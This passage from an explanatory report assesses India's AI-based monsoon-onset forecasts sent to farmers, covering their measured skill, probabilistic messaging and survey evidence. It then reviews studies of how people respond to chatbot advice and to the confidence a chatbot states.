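The table shows how much the blend improved the Brier score compared with the fixed historical average and with the calendar model.

| Test seasons | Lead time | Improvement on the fixed average | Improvement on the calendar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | One week | About 25% | About 15% |
| 2000–2024 | Up to four weeks, pooled | 5–10% | Positive |
| 1965–1978 | By week | Smaller than in 2000–2024 | Positive up to three weeks |
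| 2025 | Up to four weeks, pooled | About 20% | Positive |

The improvement over the calendar model is the one that matters to farmers. It is limited, and it is largest a week ahead, when it is too late for many choices. Amir Jina, one of the researchers, told the Chicago institute that once the rain starts it can be too late to change crops, plant more land or look for a job in the city. A farmer choosing seed three or four weeks ahead has to use the forecast when it is least accurate. Even so, a positive score that far ahead is unusual, since the best models of either kind have almost no skill at predicting weekly rainfall at that range.

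The measured skill may be somewhat overstated. The regression has roughly 150 coefficients and only 25 monsoons to estimate them from, although the researchers scored each year with a version fitted to the other years. Both AI models had also trained on weather from 2000 to 2018, which overlaps with the test period. A test on 1965–1978 avoids that overlap and showed smaller gains, but the AI models had poorer starting data for those years, before weather satellites.

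The 2025 season was the cleanest test because the researchers publicly archived each forecast when they made it. The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. Anyone who expected an early season further north because the rains had started early in Kerala would have been badly wrong. *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (Graham and Hoyer, 2025) shows a forecast map that predicted the dry stretch 15 days ahead.

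Aitken and colleagues report that the 20% improvement that year came from the fixed average doing unusually badly, while the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year. If the blend usually improves on the average by 7.5%, the average's error only had to be about 16% larger than usual to produce a 20% improvement. The forecast was most valuable when the season was unusual, so farmers should not expect the same advantage every year.

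The 2025 score also excludes forecasts sent after the monsoon had started. Forecasts went to 28 squares, each about 200 km across. In seven of them, the monsoon had already started by the researchers' definition before the first message went out. In five more, one message went out one to three days late. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the weather service declared onset over at least half of the square, and that declaration depends on wider weather patterns as well as local rain. Excluding the late messages was reasonable in a test of the model, but a farmer who trusted one could have delayed sowing when the soil was already wet.

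### Why the messages gave probabilities

Aitken and colleagues defend probabilities with a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If the ministry planned to text "the monsoon is coming" whenever the chance was above 50%, a farmer who saw 60% could work out that message from the number, so the number can't leave anyone who understands it worse off. It helps every farmer whose threshold for acting is not 50%, and under the cost-loss rule those thresholds vary from farm to farm.

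The argument depends on the forecaster being unable to tailor the advice. A ministry that knew each farmer's soil, savings and appetite for risk could tell each one what to do. India's ministry knew almost none of this about the 38.8 million farmers, and it sent one short text for each area.

A probability can still do harm if it is worse than the farmer's own estimate. Suppose a farmer has to book a tractor a week ahead, and booking is worthwhile if the chance of onset next week is at least 30%. On 26 June, she can see that the monsoon is late, puts the chance at about 42%, and books. A text message based on the fixed average would give her a 9% chance. If she believed it, she would not book the tractor, even though 9% is correct for an average year.

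Aitken and colleagues prove that people who take a forecast at face value will not be worse off on average if it is calibrated and already includes whatever they assume the forecaster has taken into account. By this standard, neither AI model's forecasts were fit to send out alone for anything beyond the coming week, even though NeuralGCM had looked skilful in earlier tests. A provider that had checked the models only against the historical average might have sent out their forecasts.

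Nobody knows how many farmers take forecasts at face value. In Telangana, farmers' expectations moved about 26% of the way to the forecast on average. Farmers may have been cautious in general, or about a quarter of them may have adopted the forecast completely while the rest ignored it. The protection matters much more in the second case.

### Why one season's profits are a poor test

Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers take precautions, and no flood comes. A trial with a million farmers would measure precisely what the precautions cost, but not whether they were worth taking, because that also depends on the floods that come in other years. Adding farmers doesn't help when they all share the same weather, so researchers would have to pool results from many seasons and places.

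Profits can also fall when a forecast makes people better off. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer without insurance earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. Drought comes one year in ten, so the farmer's average income is 90. With insurance, the farmer keeps 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought.

A forecast then rules out drought in 80% of years and puts its chance at 50% in the other 20%. The farmer buys insurance only in the risky years. Average income falls to 89.7, but the farmer no longer ends any year with nothing. Aitken and colleagues measure well-being by the square root of income, so a loss counts for more the poorer someone is. On that scale, the average rises from 9.0 to 9.3. An evaluator who looked only at average income would conclude that the forecast had slightly harmed the farmer.

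The researchers therefore prefer to count changed decisions. This gives a minimum number of farmers who benefit, because a farmer whose plans matched this year's forecast might change them in response to next year's. Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on pests, prices and luck as well.

### Where the theory is weakest

If farmers misunderstand the message, probabilities can serve them worse than a plain warning. Suppose a farmer should delay sowing whenever the chance of a false start is above 20%. A simple warning sent at that threshold would serve her well. But if she receives a text giving a 30% chance and takes anything below half to mean "no", she sows. Such misreading is a serious risk, since only about 40% of coffee growers in Karnataka understood test questions about probability before they watched an explanatory video.

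The size of the squares is another weakness. The researchers calibrated the probabilities to average rainfall over an area about 200 km across, where one side can get rain while the other stays dry. They tried to choose squares where onset dates did not vary too much, but a 70% chance for the whole square may still be wrong for a particular village. A farmer who knows that the village usually gets rain late should adjust the figure.

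The theory also assumes that one farmer's decision does not affect another's income, although forecasts on this scale could shift rural wages and crop prices. Researchers who only ask farmers whether they changed their plans will miss any effects on labourers.

### The text messages

PxD tested several rounds of messages with farmers before the season, and the researchers used focus groups to make the probabilities easier to understand. The Chicago institute reports that farmers liked to know the odds that a forecast would be right. But PxD's account of the testing doesn't include the final texts or the number of farmers who understood them. These omissions matter because, according to the theory, probabilities are better only for people who understand them, and "a 60% chance next week" and "likely next week" could lead a farmer to different decisions.

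The texts went out in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bangla and Punjabi, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Odisha's state government reached nearly a million more people with voice messages, which also work for farmers who cannot read.

In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at an Indian institute for dryland farming, argues that the messages should combine rain forecasts with information on soil moisture, heat and the crop's stage of growth. He singles out the risk of wrongly predicting an early monsoon onset. More information would help farmers judge whether the soil was ready for seed, but it would also make the messages harder to follow, and each added figure would have its own uncertainty.

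PxD and the Chicago institute both quote Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who switched to more profitable crops because the message made him confident that the season would be long enough. He called the forecast accurate, shared it with other farmers and said he would rely on scientists' information in future. He is one satisfied farmer whom the programme's own partners chose to quote, but his reaction shows that he judged a probabilistic forecast as simply right or wrong. The coffee growers' case suggests that farmers who come to trust a forecast this way can lose some of that trust the first time it seems to fail.

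### How many farmers changed their plans

According to the government, 31–52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions, mainly in how they prepared the land and when they sowed. Agritimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026) reports this figure from a minister's written reply to parliament. The government's own farm helpline conducted the underlying telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, two of the 13 states. The reply as reported includes no sample size and no explanation of whether the range reflects the two states, different decisions or different weeks.

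Human Progress' *AI Could Dramatically Improve Weather Forecasting* gives a lower figure, quoting the website Sustainability by Numbers as saying that around a quarter of the 38 million farmers changed their plans, according to a self-reported survey. This account is second-hand and wrongly dates the monsoon's arrival in southern India to early June, so the official figure is the safer starting point.

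Both figures could be correct if they describe different groups. For example, if half of the farmers who were sent a text remembered getting it, and half of those changed something, the share would be 50% among farmers who remembered the text and 25% among all who were sent it. The 25% figure could also come from an earlier survey. Determining which explanation is right would require the survey questions and details of the samples.

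Neither figure shows how many farmers changed their plans because of the forecast. The monsoon stalled for almost three weeks, so many farmers would have sown later even without a text. In Malawi, 32% of farmers outside the PICSA programme had also changed something about their crops. If a similar share of Indian farmers would have changed their plans anyway, the effect of the forecast would be between zero and 20 percentage points. The Malawian figure comes from a different question and country, but it shows how much the estimated effect could depend on a comparison group, which the Indian figures lack.

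Farmers may also have given the helpline the answer they thought the government wanted. The survey still helps show which decisions farmers connect with a forecast, and it would have been a bad sign if almost nobody had reported a change. But the official range is probably an upper limit on the programme's effect.

The ministry's partners had used a much better design a year earlier. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* describes a pilot that sent two kinds of forecast to 9.45 million farmers in five states. In Telangana, about 850,000 farmers received the Potsdam onset forecast, and researchers randomly assigned sub-districts to have either 30% or 90% of farmers receive it. Another 8.6 million farmers received the weather service's forecast of total rainfall, but only in 39 districts where that forecast had a good record. In each of those districts, a comparison group of 1,000–2,000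 randomly chosen farmers received no forecast.

The team phoned 19,000 farmers before the season and 23,000 towards its end, and planned to visit about 2,500 around harvest time. These data could show whether the texts changed beliefs, planting and income, and whether the news spread to neighbours. PxD's registry lists the study as ongoing and gives no results. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports only that 90% of the farmers in a phone survey found the forecasts useful for planting decisions and 89% wanted more of them. Farmers can easily say yes to a free text message, so these answers are weak evidence of how much they relied on the forecasts.

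Michael Kremer, an economist who helped lead the research and co-founded PxD, goes well beyond this evidence when he says the programme probably earned farmers more than 100 dollars for every dollar the government spent. Texts are so cheap that even a small gain would produce that return. If eight texts cost 4 cents, a farmer needs to gain only 4 dollars. That is plausible, but a study like the Telangana trial could not detect so small a gain, because its estimates of profit were uncertain by hundreds of dollars.

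Graham and Hoyer, both at Google, write that University of Chicago research found that advance forecasts almost doubled farmers' annual income. The Telangana trial found no clear effect on farm profit.

### A new system in 2026

The government moved the forecasting in-house for 2026, and in May the India Meteorological Department, the national weather service, launched its own AI forecast of the monsoon's onset. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that it covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory, chiefly in areas that depend on rain. The department issues a new forecast every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. The system combines physics-based models with AI, so the test results for the 2025 blend do not show how accurate the new system is.

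Blocks are much smaller than the squares used in 2025, which should make the forecasts feel more relevant, though not necessarily more accurate. Jitendra Singh, the earth sciences minister, put the system's margin of error at around four days, according to Outlook Business. Onset in a typical Indian district varies by about ten days from year to year, so a four-day error would be remarkable four weeks ahead and is more believable for a forecast made shortly before the rain. A single margin for every lead time also leaves out how much less certain the forecast is in week four than in week one, which is the most useful thing a farmer could know about it.

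Officials soon described the probabilities as a timetable. At the launch, Singh spoke of "virtually charting out the itinerary of the monsoon", according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026). The department's head said that on the day the monsoon reached Kerala, people would know when it would arrive in Uttar Pradesh or Punjab. A farmer who heard this would expect a date, and could fairly feel misled if the rain came in a different week.

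The department planned to share the forecasts through the agriculture ministry's software links and its digital farm platform, Agri Stack. Apps and state governments can then easily pass them on, but each can decide whether to keep the probabilities. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes how Telangana offered the forecasts on WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images. The University of Chicago's Indian research lab is the evaluation partner there, so better evidence on how farmers use these forecasts may follow.

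### A late start and a dry season

The season began with a visible miss by a separate forecast. The India Meteorological Department had predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, give or take four days. The department declared onset there on 4 June, nine days later than forecast and three days later than normal (India Meteorological Department, 2026). If the four days are one standard deviation, a miss that large should happen about once in 40 years. If they are a firm limit, the forecast failed. The department could have avoided this ambiguity by saying how often it expects the date to fall within the margin.

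India then received only 65% of its average June rainfall. Shagun (2026), in *These are the 111 districts the government flagged as vulnerable*, reports that sowing of summer crops was 16% behind the previous year. Dry soil alone would delay sowing, so this doesn't show that farmers were following any forecast. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, describe smallholders who face a shrinking sowing window and weak local advice. Weak advice evidently persisted in some places despite forecasts for 3,196 blocks.

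Officials said the AI system had no connection with the department's seasonal forecast of total rainfall. Farmers need to distinguish the two because they could receive a perfect forecast of the monsoon's onset and still get too little rain. That season, the monsoon covered the whole country by 9 July, one day later than normal, but total rainfall was only 87% of average.

The seasonal forecast did well nationally. Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño*, reports that the department gave a 60% chance of a deficient season. The total did fall below the department's usual cutoff of 90% of average. The forecast did much worse by region. The table uses figures from *South West Monsoon Updates* on Vikaspedia, a government information site that carries the department's own review.

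| Area | Most likely rainfall, forecast on 29 May (share of average) | Actual rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| All India | 90%, give or take 4 points | 87% |
| Northwest | Below 92% | 94% |
| Central | Below 94% | 97% |
| Southern peninsula | Below 94% | 76% |
| Northeast | 94–106% | 74% |

The forecast named the right category in only one of the four regions. It gave the most likely category for each region, so some misses were to be expected. But the northeast, where the department had expected normal rain, had its driest monsoon since 1901. In its review, the department calls the seasonal forecast accurate, which is true of the national total, but farmers depend on the rain that falls in their own area.

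The same review covers the seasonal forecast and the missed date for Kerala, but not the AI forecasts for individual blocks. A fair assessment of those forecasts would compare the probabilities for each block and week with the rain that followed, and test them against both the calendar model and the historical average. It would also need a definition of onset that matters to farmers. Officials said the new system forecasts the monsoon's advance. If that means the weather service's usual declaration, a correct forecast could still have led someone to sow just before a dry spell in June.

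Aitken and colleagues planned to keep publishing their own blended forecasts through the 2026 season. If the department also releases its weekly forecasts as originally issued, researchers could compare the two systems on the same late monsoon.

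## Chatbots: how people respond to a language model's advice and stated confidence

India's AI monsoon forecasts gave the chance of each outcome. A chatbot, which uses a language model to reply in text or speech, usually offers several suggestions without giving the chance that each will work. The user also has no track record to go by, because questions about a particular shop or field rarely recur in the same form.

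### A business mentor on WhatsApp

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested such an adviser with 640 small business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. Most of the owners sold food or clothes, farmed, or ran small services. Average profit across the group was about 19,600 shillings a month, roughly 140 US dollars. A random half could send questions over WhatsApp to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The others received links to business training guides, which the researchers expected to have little effect.

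The assistant was instructed to reply with three to five practical, low-cost strategies and explain how to carry them out. It was not required to indicate which strategies were more likely to work. Instead, the researchers warned owners at the start that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But among owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, those with the assistant ended up nearly 10% behind similar owners without it. Among owners above the median, those with the assistant may have ended up more than 15% ahead. The shortfall among weaker businesses and the difference between the two groups remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, while the gain among stronger businesses falls just short of significance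 (p = 0.09). Average profits rose by more than a quarter in both halves of the trial, so the weaker businesses that fell behind did not necessarily earn less than before.

In Telangana, too, the average effect was near zero because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Optimists and pessimists there had good reason to respond differently to the same forecast, but the weaker Kenyan businesses seem to have followed advice that harmed them.

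### Choosing which advice to follow

Weaker and stronger owners used the assistant in much the same way but differed in what they did next. In both groups, the median owner who asked it anything sent eight or nine messages and received 15 suggestions, on similar topics. When surveyed about what they had changed, 41% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising. The assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points (95% range 2 to 22) but made no clear difference among stronger owners.

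*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the research team in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes what some stronger owners did instead. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner brought in a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

Discounts can easily hurt a small business. If a trader buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount cuts her profit on each item from 20 shillings to 10, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same. That might work for a new shop on a busy street, but not for one whose neighbours already buy everything they need there. The assistant seldom had enough information to know which kind of shop it was advising, because the average question was about 14 words long.

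The split in results is better established than the reason for it. Extra discounts and advertising probably don't explain the whole loss. If they had harmed only the additional 12% of owners who turned to them, each would have had to lose roughly 80% of their income to lower the group's average by nearly 10%. Some owners may have cut prices further than they would have otherwise, or followed other poor suggestions. The research team has also changed its explanation. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), an early version of the paper, attributed the losses to weaker owners seeking help with harder problems.

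The researchers now emphasise judgement, but money could matter too. An owner can cut prices without spending anything, but she has to pay for gaming accessories. A struggling owner might recognise the better suggestion and still choose the one she could afford, much as poorer herders in southern Africa could not act on a drought forecast. Better information about which advice was sound would help owners who lack judgement, but those short of cash would still be unable to follow it.

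The owners were also unusual. Their average age was 26, more than half had finished college, and 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, according to the paper's appendix. (The team's article says 80% had never used such a tool, which contradicts the appendix.) Farmers with less schooling might find it harder to tell good advice from bad.

Other studies suggest that AI advice helps weaker users when it is reliably good for the task. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, reviews several of them. In two such cases, novice customer-support agents gained most from an assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations, and weaker writers gained most from ChatGPT. But consultants who used AI on a problem beyond its ability reached fewer correct answers than those without it. The Kenyan trial resembles the consultants' case because users had to decide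 what to accept. By this reasoning, a weaker farmer should gain from a chatbot that gives the correct fertiliser dose, but could lose from one that suggests five ways to earn more from the farm.

People also act on chatbots' advice when their health is at stake. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China. Giving patients access to a chatbot shifted later clinical decisions towards its advice. This is strong evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show that the advice was right.

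### Farm chatbots

Kisan e-Mitra, India's best-known farm chatbot, has a much narrower job than the Kenyan mentor. It answers questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays farmers a regular cash benefit, according to a minister's written answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). It had answered more than 9.2 million queries by April 2025 (Agri Times, 2025). A farmer who asks whether a payment has gone through can check the answer at the bank, so wrong answers should be discovered quickly.

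Official figures count queries rather than correct answers. *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*, a page by the chatbot's developer, Wadhwani AI, reports over 3 million resolved grievances from about 290,000 farmers. At about ten per farmer, some may be repeated attempts to settle the same problem.

Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, gives advice on growing crops. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, report that it has handled over 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. They also tested how well language models answered farmers' questions from the Indian state of Bihar. Local experts corrected a set of answers, and the team split these into single facts, such as applying 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI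 model, included 26.2% of the experts' facts in its answers, and 50.3% after extra training on such facts.

An answer can omit a fact without stating anything false, but a farmer who learns the dose and not the timing can still damage a crop. The team's F1 score, which combines completeness with the share of the model's statements that match the experts' facts, rose from 37.2% to 51.8%. If the team calculated F1 from the overall averages, the share of matching statements fell from about 64% to 53%, so the extra training made answers more complete but also added more statements that the experts had not made. Some of those additions may be correct. These figures describe experimental models, not the public version of Farmer.Chat, which looks up its answers in a library of farming documents.

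A model's low confidence in an answer is one reason Digital Green sends it to expert reviewers. Their review can improve the chatbot over time, but it doesn't warn the farmer, who may act on the answer before an expert sees it.

A Ghanaian system has an extension agent check each draft of advice before the farmer receives it. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), 36 farmers strongly agreed that knowing about this check made them trust the advice more. The paper says this proves that purely automated advice is less credible than checked advice. A survey of 36 users cannot prove that, especially since it asked them to judge the effect on their own trust. The extra trust is justified only if busy agents catch the errors. If they approve drafts without reading them closely, farmers will rely more on advice that is no better than an unchecked draft.

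Farmers need to understand an AI adviser's answers before they can judge them, and some struggle to. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a survey of over 800 farmers, 38% of them women, who had used early versions of AI advisers in Kenya and Bihar. A third said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so.

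A randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages should show whether Farmer.Chat changes what farmers do. The trial began in September 2025 and runs until March 2027, according to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. The researchers will measure farmers' knowledge, use of new techniques, output and income. The updated plan covers two growing seasons and adds training for other farmers in some villages, which may help to show how advice spreads.

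Trials of this kind can detect changes in farming practice. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, studied 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha and found that a phone advice service improved their knowledge and their use of recommended practices. But the service did not use a language model, so the farmers did not have to sort through suggestions of mixed quality, as the Kenyan owners did.

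### Whether doubt marks the errors

An expression of doubt helps a user only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when nobody had asked them to hedge.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 11 | 33 | 44 |
| Right answers | 6 | 50 | 56 |

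Someone who double-checked only the hedged answers would catch 11 errors and miss 33. The test included questions that left out necessary information, so its error rate is probably higher than in ordinary use.

Those incomplete questions matter for farming because people often ask, for example, how much fertiliser to use without naming the crop. When models answered incomplete questions without asking for clarification, their answers were wrong 52% of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) included the model's assumptions or a note that information was missing. A farmer who received advice meant for a different crop or region would usually have had no warning.

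Researchers can get a better signal by measuring a model's confidence directly, for example from the probability it assigns to its own answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which reviews such measurements, notes that a signal can be calibrated without showing which answers are wrong, like a forecast that always gives the historical chance of rain.

Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called the AUC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. In the review, the AUC is usually between 70% and 85% for factual questions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, it was only 56% for the models' unprompted hedges.

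Even with the better signal, a chatbot that stayed silent whenever it was unsure would be much less useful. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong. According to the review, cutting the error rate to 5% would mean withholding more than half of the right answers. The chatbot would then answer about 39 questions, 37 of them correctly, and refuse the other 61.

### What readers infer from an answer

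Most people never see a model's confidence as a number and have to infer it from the wording. In online experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans each read answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models' own confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 75–78%, compared with 59–60% for the participants' estimates. On the exam questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

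Longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This could be a particular problem for chatbots that give detailed advice, such as the Kenyan assistant, whose average answer was more than ten times as long as the question.

In a second set of experiments, answers began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers varied this wording independently of the model's confidence, then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates followed the model's accuracy more closely, so expressions of doubt lowered belief in wrong answers more than in right ones.

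But participants' own choices were no more accurate. When they gave a different answer from the model's on the exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

People can benefit more from a chatbot's expressions of doubt when they can look for a better answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed these phrases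 at random, so they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. The first row shows how often people without the AI gave that answer.

| What participants saw | Same answer when the AI was right | Same answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI answers, never any doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
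| "I'm not sure" group: answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| "I'm not sure" group: answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear" group: answers without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| "It's not clear" group: answers with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% |

When the AI expressed doubt, people relied less on both its right and wrong answers, but the drop was larger for wrong ones. "I'm not sure" cut agreement by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and by 8.4 when it was wrong. "It's not clear" cut agreement by 11.7 and 15.2 points, respectively. People still agreed with the AI's wrong answers far more often than they would have reached those answers on their own.

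Across all eight questions, the "I'm not sure" group got 72.8% right, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI expressed no doubt and 74.2% for people without the AI. The "It's not clear" group got 67.9%, which was not significantly better than the group whose AI expressed no doubt. Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person phrases hold people's attention better. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" also agreed less with the AI's wrong answers that expressed no doubt, perhaps because the phrase made them warier of the whole system. They were less willing to use the system in future.

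These results depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong. By the table's figures, adding "I'm not sure" to an answer improves people's accuracy only if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For "It's not clear", the limit is about 57%. Above those levels, the right answers that people reject outnumber the wrong answers they avoid. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, adding "I'm not sure" would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The estimates come from eight questions and are uncertain, but they show why a chatbot that is usually right could make people's decisions worse by hedging every answer.

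Participants could also check answers easily, and 93% of those without the AI searched the internet. A farmer with a diseased crop may have only the chatbot and a neighbour to ask. That is closer to the situation of Steyvers and colleagues' participants, whose decisions did not improve.

### Phrases, percentages and highlighted words

Small changes in wording can greatly affect reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested dozens of phrases with trivia questions and recorded how often people relied on the answer.

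| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The results for "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" differ by 28 points, although the phrases mean almost the same thing. Some of that difference may be chance, because each phrase probably had only about 25 responses (the percentages are all multiples of four). The drop for "I'm not sure" is much too large to be chance. People responded to the phrase itself, so in this task it would have discouraged them from relying on a right answer about as much as on a wrong one.

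People disagree about what a chatbot's confidence rating means, even when it is a number. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even perfectly calibrated ratings would encourage her to rely on the AI too much.

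The same team showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Many screenshots marked the answer as high or low confidence, using words, labels or percentages (85% or 30%). On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. The drop was about the same for right and wrong answers, and it was tiny considering that an answer with a 30% chance of being right is probably wrong. The experiment didn't test whether people would act on the answers.

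Marking uncertainty word by word can even increase reliance on an AI's answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people shown these marks agreed with the AI more often but became no better at spotting its errors. A coarser format, marking uncertain relations between parts of the answer, led people to click fewer links and search the web less, without changing how often they agreed. They may have treated the marks as a check the AI had already done for them.

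All four experiments with reported designs (Steyvers et al., Kim et al., Warren et al. and *Relying on the Unreliable*) used low-stakes online tasks. Steyvers et al. and Kim et al. paid participants a flat fee, so a wrong answer didn't reduce their pay. A farmer with a season's income at risk might check a doubtful answer more carefully, or might follow it anyway because doing nothing seems worse. The Kenyan trial had real stakes, but it gave every owner the same general warning and no confidence ratings for individual suggestions, so it can't show whether such ratings would have protected the weaker businesses.

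### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known psychology studies from before chatbots became common appear to conflict on how people respond to computer advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people were paid for accurate forecasts and chose whether to use an algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then revised them after receiving advice. They relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

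The results are compatible because only Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm fail. People may expect an algorithm to be very accurate and then lower their opinion of it sharply when it makes a mistake. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Farmers with decades of experience might do the same.

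Warren and colleagues' experiment fits this account. After rating the chatbot, participants learned whether its answer had been right. Among those who had seen a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues compare this pattern to algorithm aversion.

However, it can be rational to react more strongly to errors than to successes. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 76% of the time is 76 points too optimistic when it is wrong and 24 points too pessimistic when it is right. If people revise their trust in proportion to how much the result surprises them, as in the simple model of the Karnataka coffee growers, trust should fall about three times as much after an error as it rises after a success. This matches the result of the experiment. To show that people are especially averse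 to algorithms, researchers would have to compare this reaction with the reaction to a human adviser who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues included a human alternative, but Warren and colleagues did not.

Stating low confidence in advance protected trust only slightly. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the chatbot had shown high confidence and by 0.41 when it had shown low confidence. Part of that difference probably arose because people initially trusted the high-confidence answers more. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of confidence and the source label no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. Stated probabilities also did not soften coffee growers' reactions to a false alarm.

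Newer work helps explain how appreciation can turn into aversion, but doesn't show how long the aversion lasts when people depend on the advice. Warren and colleagues' participants judged a chatbot by one answer and never used it again. A farmer who asks many questions could learn which kinds of answer to trust if the mistakes become visible, but they often won't. For example, a farmer who applies too little fertiliser on a chatbot's advice may blame the poor harvest on the rain.

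## How an AI adviser can state its uncertainty

A farmer who spreads the wrong dose of fertiliser on a chatbot's advice may blame the rain for her poor harvest, and would have trouble finding the mistake even if she suspected it. If the wrong dose reduces her harvest by 10%, and her harvests already vary by about 20% from year to year, she would need about 32 seasons with the advice and 32 without it to detect the loss with the usual margin of two standard errors. Rain forecasts are much easier to check, because everyone in the village can see whether it rained and a weather service can score its forecasts against decades of records.

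### Where the comparison with forecasts breaks down

AI advice poses much the same problem for users as forecasts do, so much of what we have learned from forecasts should apply to chatbots. The evidence on how people learn to trust a source applies less well, because a chatbot seldom answers the same question twice.

Calibration is harder to interpret when an adviser answers different kinds of questions. Suppose a chatbot states 70% confidence in every answer. Half of its questions are about benefit payments, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about crop pests, where it is right 50% of the time. Overall it is perfectly calibrated, but a farmer who asks only about pests gets wrong answers half the time. A provider therefore has to check calibration separately for each kind of question.

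When a chatbot writes "70%", the figure may be only plausible text. Users have good reason to treat it as a forecast only after someone has graded enough similar answers to know that about 70% of them are right. Even the AI weather models used in India gave overconfident probabilities until researchers corrected them.

A chatbot is sometimes uncertain about things that people can find out. Nobody can know in May when the monsoon will start, but an extension agent can often tell by looking at a leaf whether armyworm made the holes in it. If a chatbot gives a 70% probability that armyworm made them, it should also tell the farmer how to check.

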